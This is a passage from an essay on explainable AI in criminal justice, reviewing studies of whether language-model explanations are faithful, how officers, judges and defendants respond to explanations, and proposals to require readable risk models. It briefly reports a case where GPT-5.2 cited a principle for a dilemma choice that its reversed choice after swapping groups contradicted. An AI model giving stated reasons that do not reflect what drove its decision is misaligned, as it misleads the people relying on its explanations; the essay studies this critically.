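There is also evidence in favour of stated reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them short profiles with a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other language models saw the first answer and predicted the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

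gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, the gain would be 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some access to their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

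However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, which seemed to apply whichever group was in the car's path. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

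Two other studies from 2025, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), suggest that stated reasons are more reliable when the model cannot do the task without them. For example, a model may need to write down intermediate dates to work out a release date from several overlapping prison sentences. If it needs them to get the right answer, those dates are likely to be part of how it got there, and a clerk can check them. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can be incomplete.

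A risk judgement doesn't have this protection. A formula with five inputs produces the COMPAS violence score, and a language model can write "high risk" before any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agency could test how much its tool depends on written reasoning by asking for the label alone. If the labels hardly changed, the model did not need the reasoning, and its good answers would be no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

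The reasoning can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped on average, and the cases they used resemble risk judgements in that a model can answer them without writing out intermediate steps. But a defendant has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### Different explanations for different groups

Even when two people get the same decision, one may get a fuller explanation and so have more to contest. Veldanda looked for such differences by having language models justify fixed decisions in 80 scenarios about hiring, medicine, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually a name.

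Veldanda reports statistically significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and how cautiously the model phrased its conclusions. This result is much weaker than it sounds because it is based on the size of the difference in each pair, regardless of which version scored higher. Two texts about different people will almost never be identical, so ordinary variation in wording could produce a significant result. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect.

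The results that show which group had the higher figure are more informative. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for people presented as Muslim contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, although this came from only eight scenarios. The gap between racial minorities and white people was about two words, which could easily be chance. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. These results justify testing a tool before a court uses it, but they do not establish that defendants from minorities get worse explanations.

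Older explanation methods can have a similar problem. Veldanda cites an audit by Balagopalan and colleagues that found LIME's explanations matched the model better for some groups than for others, in datasets that included criminal justice data.

### Could a legal duty to explain accept such text?

A law that requires a faithful explanation should not accept a language model's reasons for a risk rating on their own. The EU's Court of Justice required an account of the procedure "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and a model's text is at best a hypothesis about that procedure. An agency could use the text if it also tested it, which would take at least four checks:

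1. Compare every factual statement with the file.
2. Run the unchanged file several times. If the label or the main reason varies, the agency should not present one run as the explanation.
3. Change each fact that the text calls decisive, and confirm that the label changes.
4. Change facts that the text omits, starting with neighbourhood, name, race and religion. If one of them changes the label, the explanation is incomplete and the agency should not rely on the rating.

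The agency would also need to run the paired test on hundreds of files before using the tool, because small influences do not show up reliably in a single case. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the model's instructions.

As with other explanations, passing the test would not prove the reasons complete, since nobody can try every fact. The agency can also give the defendant the results of the reruns directly, so the model's written reasons add little except readability.

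A language model is safer for explaining a result that something else calculated. If a points table produced the score, the model could explain the arithmetic in plain English or translate it for a defendant who doesn't speak the court's language. The defendant's lawyer could then check every sentence against the table.

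## What do explanations do to the judges, police officers and defendants who receive them?

The way people respond to an explanation determines whether a faithful one protects defendants by helping someone find mistakes, and whether an unfaithful one does harm by misleading someone. Researchers have tested how readers respond by showing explanations to police officers, members of the public and people asked to imagine themselves in court. The explanations had little measurable effect on how officers treated an algorithm's advice, but a clearer effect on people at the receiving end, who became more trusting and less inclined to appeal.

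### The hope and the fear

Supporters hope that explanations will help officials follow good advice and reject bad advice. If a judge learns that a tool rated a defendant as high risk because of three arrests, and she knows that two of them were somebody else's, she can disregard the rating. Critics fear that explanations make all advice more persuasive, including wrong advice. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) cites some evidence for both views. In work by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, but in an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, they persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

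Explanations are meant to produce what researchers call appropriate reliance. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a book chapter that draws on work at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, describes this as neither stubbornly rejecting an AI's recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

Trust alone is a poor measure of this. Suppose a tool advises a judge to detain or release each of 100 defendants, and its advice is right for 80 of them. When the judge rejects the advice, she does the opposite. These figures are invented:

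| | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Explanation raises trust in all advice | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Explanation helps her tell good advice from bad | 72 | 6 | 86 |

In the second row, the judge follows 75% of all advice instead of 60%. Her decisions improve on average only because the tool is usually right. She also follows bad advice for three more people. If the tool were right about only 40 of the 100, the same rise in trust would reduce her correct decisions from 48 to 45. Researchers therefore have to measure how often judges follow good advice and bad advice separately to find out whether the hope or the fear came true.

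### Police officers

Selten and colleagues ran an online experiment with 124 Dutch street-level officers and a realistic mock-up of a system the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three reports, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two locations from which to cut off the suspects' escape. The AI recommended one of the two.

The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation fitted officers' professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. In the robbery case, one location was close to a highway, and officers had said in earlier interviews that such robbers almost always escape by highway in fast cars. The explanation for recommending that location gave the same reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results:

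| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation significantly more when it matched what they already thought. Adding an explanation did not significantly change their trust (estimated effect +0.13 points, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.40). A small effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least for short explanations like these. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

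Selten and colleagues see this as evidence of confirmation bias, the habit of accepting information that supports one's existing view. They found less sign of automation bias, which means following a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer with good judgement may therefore reject a faulty tool's advice. But an officer who is prejudiced against a neighbourhood will see no reason to object to a tool with the same bias, and a fair tool may not change that officer's mind, even with an explanation.

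The experiment did not test whether explanations help officers catch mistakes, because neither location was right or wrong. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, used a task with correct answers. They recruited 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 laypeople. In each of eight rounds, participants read an officer's notes, chose where to send a police patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

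One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also saw an explanation as text, charts or both. The explanation showed the AI's confidence, the contribution of factors such as past crime and geography, and a similar earlier case.

None of the three forms of explanation made laypeople significantly better at following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, or changed how much they said they trusted the AI. People who saw charts, with or without text, rated the explanations as more useful than the group without any did. The reported statistics overstate the certainty of that difference because the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as coming from eight different people.

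Among the retired officers, those who saw text and charts together reported average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the rest. With about three officers in each group, this could easily be chance. Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation, much as the serving officers in the earlier study seem to have done. One wrote that everyday language instead of jargon had helped them decide to follow the AI. This is a small example of what sceptics fear, because clear wording has no bearing on whether a patrol is going to the right place.

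However, the design made it hard for any explanation to succeed. The AI was fictional, and Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which choices counted as correct. They made the AI right in two of the four rounds in which they classed it as highly trustworthy and in two of the four in which they did not, so its supposed trustworthiness did not help participants tell good advice from bad. A real explanation can contain something more useful, such as an arrest that the officer knows to be false. The result is good evidence that adding charts and percentages is not enough, but weaker evidence against explanations in general.

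Both teams also wrote the explanations themselves, without a working model to explain. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to plausible text and could not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

Serving officers may also want something different from what lawmakers intend. Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, software that sorts documents into categories. These employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether the model was interpretable or understandable. That is reasonable for people with many documents to sort, but Article 14 of the AI Act relies on the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits. Explanations designed only around staff preferences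 might not give them enough information to do so.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* treats an explanation as one of several influences on whether an officer relies on AI appropriately, along with the task, the person and the organisation. Ideally, an explanation gives the officer grounds to follow the recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. The experiments above left little room for cross-checking, which may be the most valuable of the three. An officer who learns that a score depends on a recent arrest can look up the arrest rather than decide from the explanation alone whether to believe the score.

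### People who predict risk

Unlike officers choosing a location, judges who use risk scores have to estimate what a particular person will do. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use such a score when it comes without an explanation. They recruited 554 American laypeople online and showed each one profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or miss a court date. One group also saw a risk score. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do and paid participants more for accurate predictions.

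The score came from a model that used age, type of offence, and earlier missed court dates, arrests and convictions. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. People who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Participants also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. A score higher than they would otherwise have predicted influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score indicated for Black defendants. This bias arises when people interpret the score, after the tool has produced it, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not reveal it.

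Green and Chen ran a second set of experiments that year, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which covered loan applications as well as pretrial release. They varied how they presented the risk assessment and structured the task. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than they were without the tool. But under every version, participants failed to judge the tool's accuracy, failed to rely on it more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it.

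Green and Chen also cite experiments by others that are discouraging for supporters of a mandate. In one, people performed no better with a simple model than with a black box. In another, changing the explanation did not affect people's accuracy. People have even trusted algorithms that gave them random information, because someone had described the algorithms as accurate, so a false assurance can evidently persuade people about as well as a true one when they can't check it.

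These results are most relevant to an official who glances at a score and makes a prediction. They are less relevant to a defence lawyer who checks a points table against a client's record, because the lawyer can find a wrong entry without being good at predicting crime.

What laypeople do online may also be a poor guide to what judges do. In 2011, Kentucky required its courts to use a risk assessment in all pretrial release decisions. According to an analysis that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, then fell back towards its original level. These judges were plainly not deferring to the tool. They may have been right, since a judge may know things about a defendant that a tool does not, or they may have been too cautious.

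Kentucky's experience fits the Dutch finding that professionals stick to their own judgement. But it concerns recommendations, so it does not show whether a good explanation would have changed the judges' minds. If explanations barely influence officials, both the fear that they will make judges defer to bad scores and the hope that they will help judges check the software effectively are somewhat exaggerated.

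### People who receive the decision

Explanations seem to have more effect on the people a decision is about. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, though not necessarily in a criminal case. One group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

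Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so on average people still leaned towards appealing.

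A general description of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself. This should worry anyone who hopes that explanations will expose errors. A general description might give someone a good reason to think that the system is usually reliable, but the 23-year-old woman from the earlier example could not learn from it that the court had counted somebody else's arrest against her.

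The Dublin researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that a court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. Under the relational theory of fair procedure, showing this respect has value in itself, but a false explanation could send the same signal.

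*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports two experiments on Dutch police software that advises members of the public, the second with 1,005 participants. Explanations of any form increased both trust and behaviour that depended on trust. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Advice from a police website is much less serious than a prison sentence, so the effect may not be the same size in sentencing. But if any explanation reassures people, an agency has little reason to spend money on making its explanations accurate.

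Courts that use AI do need to address perceived unfairness. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that ordinary people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one, although the gap can be narrowed and perhaps closed. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so courts have good reason to care about this perception, but they should still want people to trust their rulings because the rulings deserve trust.

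### When are fewer appeals a good thing?

A person who decides not to appeal a correct ruling avoids legal costs and months of false hope, and leaves the court more time for other cases. But if the ruling is wrong, that decision may keep someone in prison who should be free, and it hides the error from everyone else. If the software misread a defendant's record because of a fault that affects hundreds of files, an appeal might have been the first sign of the fault.

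The total number of appeals does not show which of these is happening. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a court makes 1,000 rulings against defendants, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| | Appeals against right rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Total appeals | Wrong rulings nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 360 | 40 | 400 | 60 |
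| Explanation that reveals errors | 320 | 80 | 400 | 20 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a fifth. The first leaves ten more wrong rulings unchallenged than no explanation would, while the second leaves 30 fewer. A court that judged its explanations by the number of appeals would think them equally good, and the reassuring one would probably be easier to write.

The reported Dublin figures do not separate correct unfavourable rulings from wrong ones, so they cannot show whether explanations help people recognise errors or mainly reassure them. A follow-up experiment could test this by putting a mistake in half of the imagined case files, such as an arrest that the participant knows never happened. If explanations made people with accurate files less likely to intend to appeal and people with inaccurate files more likely to, supporters of a mandate would have strong evidence. If explanations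 lowered the intention to appeal in both groups, they would mainly be reassuring people.

Such an experiment should also include unfaithful explanations. A person whose explanation left out the false arrest might be less likely to appeal than someone who got no explanation and asked a lawyer to review the whole file.

### From experiments to courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and describe it as fragmented across several disciplines, whose different assumptions and concepts make it hard to assess what is known. The experiments on explanations have the same problem. The officers in the first Dutch study rated their trust in an imaginary system, the patrol experiment scored people against invented answers, and the Dublin participants imagined losing a case. Only Green and Chen compared people's predictions with what real defendants did, and their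 participants were laypeople with no power over anyone's liberty.

Professionals are hard to recruit for this research. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited retired officers because serving ones were hesitant to take part amid discussions about the EU's AI Act. Selten and colleagues surveyed serving officers, but of the about 400 who received the survey, 152 responded. Officers with strong views about AI may have been either more likely or less likely to respond.

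A single session also cannot show what happens after years of use. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields that have long used highly reliable systems. An officer may be wary of an AI at first, but stop reading its explanations after 500 sensible recommendations. An early mistake could instead make a whole police station distrust the tool.

Defendants in real cases face pressures that a survey leaves out. Someone in a cell may want to appeal no matter how the court explains its decision, or may give up because she cannot afford a lawyer. What people say in a survey about appealing is therefore only a rough guide to whether they would do so. Most of the experiments also had one person reading an explanation alone. In court, a defence lawyer can tell the judge that the explanation is wrong and a prosecutor can defend it, so an explanation that would fool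 a lone reader might not mislead the judge. That safeguard is weak when neither lawyer can test the model.

Explaining a decision may not reveal failures in how the system was built or managed. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examined a model that Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. The model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. It was trained on data from earlier checks, and officials themselves had chosen many of the people to check, so some groups may have been overrepresented in the data. The city's audit court found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system and that the department using it was not open enough with the people affected.

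Buszydlik and colleagues identified five types of hazard and concluded that explanation methods might reasonably address only a small fraction of the dangers in systems like this one. Welfare checks differ from criminal trials, but a police force could make the same mistakes with its burglary tool. If it trained the tool on arrests from the streets its officers already watched most, an officer could read an accurate explanation of every score and still not learn how many burglars lived elsewhere.

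A court could get better evidence by providing explanations in randomly chosen cases and asking independent reviewers to examine a sample of all the rulings. The sample needs to include rulings that nobody appealed, because if explanations discouraged justified appeals, the appeal court's records would not show it.

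## Would requiring models that people can read solve the problem?

Requiring readable models would solve much of the problem for risk scores. If the model is a short table or list of rules, an agency needs no separate explanation that might be wrong, and most of the evidence suggests that the agency gives up little or no accuracy by using one. The requirement is harder to apply to face recognition and DNA analysis, and a model that everyone can read may still be unfair.

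### The proposal

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin suggested two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would let an organisation introduce a black box but require it to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The organisation would therefore have to try those methods, and others could judge whether any extra accuracy from the black box was worth having.

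Garrett and Rudin developed the idea for criminal cases. They would require interpretable models wherever the output could help investigate and potentially convict someone, including in a facial recognition search that the jury never hears about. They want the same presumption for bail and sentencing. To use a black box, the government would have to show something like a compelling interest, the demanding test that American courts apply when the state restricts a fundamental right. As of 2024, they knew of no American law or bill that required this.

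Who has the burden of proof matters a great deal. A defendant cannot show that a readable model would have done as well, because she has neither the data nor the staff to build one. The agency has the data, or can demand them from its supplier.

### Reading a published model

Rudin prints in full a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned the model from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

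| Line | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| 2 | If not, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | If not, more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

The user starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the defendant. Line 1 covers young men, even if they have no record. Line 2 covers men and women in a narrow age range who have a short record, and line 3 covers anyone with a longer one. All other defendants get "no arrest".

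The 23-year-old woman with somebody else's arrest on her file does not fit line 1. If her arrests are counted as prior offences, she has two, so she meets line 2 and the prediction is "arrest". If the record is corrected, she has one offence and fits neither line 2 nor line 3, so the prediction becomes "no arrest". She can prove in a few seconds that the error decided the result.

An explanation taken from this list, such as "Line 2 applied to you", is faithful because it describes the calculation itself, whereas LIME or SHAP would summarise that calculation using a second one. A clerk could still copy out the wrong line or use an old version of the list, but anyone with the list and the person's file could catch the mistake. Rudin contrasts explanations of this kind with a post-hoc explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time, and so is wrong for one person in ten.

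Readers can also see what is wrong with the rules. For a woman of 20 with three prior offences, the rules predict no arrest. They predict an arrest once she turns 21, then no arrest again once she turns 24. They predict an arrest for a man of 19 because of his age and sex alone. A defence lawyer could raise both objections with a judge without hiring an expert.

A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin points out that the COMPAS form has more than 130 entries, and that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 73% with 130 entries and 3% with the three facts in this list.

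### Does readability cost accuracy?

According to Garrett and Rudin, a model does not have to be complex to be accurate, though judges and scholars often assume it does. Many tests of this use a measure called AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Recidivism tools typically get between 0.64 and 0.71, according to *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026).

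That article also describes a 2018 study in which Dressel and Farid gave people recruited online seven facts about each defendant in a group from Broward County. On average, the recruits' predictions of reoffending were correct 62.1% of the time, nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a formula with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, that was as accurate as COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared lists like the one above with COMPAS, using ten groups of defendants whom the algorithm had not learned from.

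Matching COMPAS proves little, however, because COMPAS appears to be secret rather than complex. The claim about accuracy has to be tested against complex models. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) makes that comparison for six types of reoffending over two periods, in both Broward County and Kentucky. The 2026 article tested a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs.

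| Study | Data | Readable model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Broward County | Two-input formula, equal to COMPAS | COMPAS: 65.4% correct |
| Angelino and colleagues | Broward County | Rule lists: 66.5% correct | COMPAS: 66.0% correct |
| Wang and colleagues, two-year predictions | Broward County, 1,954 records | Best readable model | Best standard method differed by 0.003 to 0.017 AUC |
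| Wang and colleagues, two-year predictions | Kentucky, about 250,000 records | Best readable model | Best standard method differed by 0.007 to 0.009 AUC |
| *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling* | Broward County, 6,172 people | AUC 0.71 | Black boxes: AUC 0.70 to 0.72 |

In Broward County no standard method was best throughout, and simple formulas sometimes beat complex ones. In Kentucky, which had far more data, XGBoost, a complex method, beat the other standard methods on every task. A difference of 0.008 means that in 1,000 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the better model would put about eight more pairs in the right order.

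The readable models that came this close in Kentucky were longer than the points tables, some of which had only three lines and which did somewhat worse. For general reoffending over two years, the points table was slightly less accurate than the Public Safety Assessment, which courts already use. Wang and colleagues also classed long weighted sums as non-interpretable, so some of the standard methods in their comparison were simple in form but had many terms, though XGBoost is clearly a black box.

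Other recent work is less favourable to readable models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model, and describes the difference as a real loss. Both scores are far above what recidivism tools achieve, so the outcome was much easier to predict and the gap may not carry over to courts. The result still shows that making a model readable can reduce its predictive performance. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a review, found that black boxes often perform better than traditional methods, but recommended them only for highly complex data.

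Rudin co-wrote several of the favourable studies, including those by Angelino and Wang, so it matters whether others agree. Dressel and Farid's result and the 2026 comparison both support her, but older research was more divided. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) recounts that in 2013 Berk and Bleich argued that sophisticated methods brought substantial gains in accuracy, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage over conventional statistics.

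The evidence that readable models sacrifice little accuracy is therefore good when the inputs are mainly age and criminal record, but much weaker for richer data. A company might say that its model finds warning signs in thousands of pages of case notes that no table contains, and none of these recidivism comparisons would refute that. Garrett and Rudin also go too far when they say that black boxes consistently underperform, since XGBoost did not in Kentucky. Their better argument is that staff can find errors in a model they understand and then improve it. Rudin saw this happen in a project to predict electrical failures in New York. Different methods scored within 1% of one another on fixed data, but understanding the results helped the team correct the data and make better predictions.

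### Why very different models do equally well

Researchers call the models that do almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If F is the family of models under consideration and ε is a small tolerance:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

For criminal records, this set is often large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to noise, the part of an outcome that the data cannot predict. Whether someone reoffends may depend on a job offer or a quarrel months after the assessment. Suppose 100 people have nearly identical files and 40 reoffend. A complex model can pick up tiny differences that happened to separate the 40 from the other 60, but those differences probably won't predict who reoffends among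 the next 100. When analysts notice that complex models do badly on new cases, they switch to a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models perform well.

When many different models are about equally good, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that the argument requires enough noise and simple models that can approximate the complex ones well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a practical test, in which an agency would run several very different methods on its data. If they all scored about the same, a simple model could probably match them.

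The theory also helps to explain why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. A simple model that explains a black box faithfully has to reproduce its results for everyone, including its mistakes, while a simple model that replaces it only has to be right about as often. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, while predicting noisy real outcomes does not.

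But models with similar overall accuracy can treat the same person differently. Wang and colleagues publish a points table for Broward County that gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The predicted risk is:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

That comes to 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. If the woman's genuine arrest led to a recent charge, she has two points and a 50% risk whether or not the court removes the false arrest. Under the rule list, removing the false arrest changes her result. Both models come from the same county's records and both are easy to read, so if the law required readable models, someone would still have to choose between these two. But she could see how that choice affected her result.

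### Faces, DNA and language models

A photograph has no ready-made variables such as "number of prior arrests", and Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best method for images, sound and large bodies of text. They recommend networks with a structure that people can partly follow. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by finding parts of a new picture that resemble parts of pictures it learned from, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The similarities are part of the calculation, so showing them to a user is not a post-hoc explanation. Networks of this kind have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

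A facial recognition program built this way might show that a match depended mostly on the left eyebrow, and an examiner could notice that the eyebrow was a shadow. This would be useful, but a points table provides more. The examiner would see which parts the network rated as similar but not why, because nobody can read how it calculates each similarity. Good results on clear pictures of birds are also weak evidence that the method would work on blurred security footage, and even weaker evidence that it would work on voices. Garrett and Rudin think local governments are right to stop using facial recognition until a readable system exists.

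For DNA mixtures, supporters of readable models point to free, open-source programs such as LRmix Studio. A specialist may be able to follow the statistical steps in these programs, but most defendants could not. A law would have to say whether being readable by an expert is enough. If it is, a defendant without an expert gains little from the requirement.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that Rudin's advice is out of date in many fields because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would have the language model extract facts from documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts draw up in advance. The network would do the reasoning, and people could inspect and challenge it. The proposal is still a design, and its hardest problem, translating ordinary language reliably into the network's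 variables, remains unsolved. If the language model misread a police report, the network's reasoning would be readable and correct but based on a false fact.

Leonelli is right about summarising a file, which no table can do. But courts already have short tables for rating a defendant's risk, so an agency that uses a language model for risk scores has chosen a black box over a readable alternative.

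### Bias, length and secrecy

A readable model can be as biased as its data. Angelino and colleagues found similar racial disparities in their rule lists and COMPAS. Both flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of white ones as likely to reoffend, among those who did reoffend and among those who did not. Some critics conclude that courts should abandon risk assessment altogether, since arrest records reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest.

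Supporters of readable models can reply that a black box trained on the same arrests would have the same problem, and that it would be harder to see. When a table has a line for arrests, lawyers can argue that it should count only convictions. Wang and colleagues made that change for Kentucky, using convictions instead of arrests both for people's past records and for the reoffending they predicted. Someone would still have to compare results by race to find out how large a gap remained.

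Length is another problem. For general reoffending in Kentucky, one of the more accurate readable models has 28 weighted lines and a starting value. A second prior arrest adds 0.6762 to the score, and being 20 or younger adds 0.0082. A patient lawyer with a spreadsheet can work out that all eight age lines together add about 0.31, less than half as much as the second arrest. A judge in a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes will not. The three-line table is much easier to use but slightly less accurate, so choosing among readable models still involves some of the trade-off between accuracy and ease of use that they were supposed to avoid.

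A company can also keep a simple formula secret, as Northpointe does with the weights in COMPAS. Garrett and Rudin note that a company could show a defendant how the model reached her score without letting outsiders test the whole model. A mandate therefore has to require publication as well as simplicity. Companies would object that nobody can make money from a four-line list, and Rudin agrees that there is no clear business model for one. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. The computer scientists writing in Communications of the ACM propose that governments put the requirement in their purchasing rules, so that a company unwilling to disclose its system could not sell it to a court.

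A clear scoring table also doesn't show that the scores are accurate where a court uses them. When Wang and colleagues trained standard methods on data from Kentucky and tested them in Broward County, AUC for general reoffending over two years fell by 0.035 to 0.060. When they trained in Broward County and tested in Kentucky, it fell by 0.051 to 0.086, and by as much as 0.120 for the readable models. These losses are several times larger than the gap between readable models and black boxes. A court that wants accurate scores should therefore worry more about where the training data came from than about whether the model is simple.

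People can also use a sound scoring table unfairly. Wang and colleagues cite Stevenson's study of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky, where the formula was public throughout. Stevenson found that the gap between Black and white release rates seemed to widen after the assessment was introduced. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants gained more across the state.

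### How to write the rule

Lawmakers would first have to define "interpretable", and Rudin says no single definition fits every field. They could list permitted forms, such as points tables and decision trees, but a company could comply with a tree that has 10,000 branches. A practical test would work better for risk scores. An ordinary defence lawyer who has the model and the file should be able to reproduce the score by hand and say which entries would change it. An agency could try this test on a sample of lawyers before buying the tool. Image and DNA software would need a separate standard based on what an independent expert can follow.

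Neither the company selling the tool nor the police force that wants to use it should decide whether it passes. Garrett and Rudin address their presumption to judges and to the officials who choose the systems. Judges alone would not be enough, because two courts could disagree about the same product and most American defendants plead guilty before anyone examines the evidence. An independent body could approve tools before agencies buy them, and judges could still reject a result in a particular case.

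The exception allowing black boxes is the hardest part to draft. Rudin's stricter rule bans a black box when a readable model has "the same level of performance". Read literally, that rule might have allowed XGBoost in Kentucky because of a lead of less than 0.01 in AUC. The law should therefore set a minimum advantage in advance, preferably in terms a legislator can judge, such as how many fewer people per 1,000 the court would detain needlessly. The test should use recent local cases that neither model has learned from, and enough of them to rule out chance. In Wang and colleagues' tests on general reoffending over two years, AUC typically varied by about 0.02 between groups of defendants in Broward County, where a lead of 0.01 would therefore mean little, but by only 0.003 or 0.004 in Kentucky.

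An agency could also win an exception by making a poor attempt at a readable model. Rudin concedes that good ones take expertise and computing effort, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. The approving body could guard against this by giving outside researchers secure access to the data and a few months to build a better model. The weaker of Rudin's rules is much easier to evade, because the agency would report only its own attempt.

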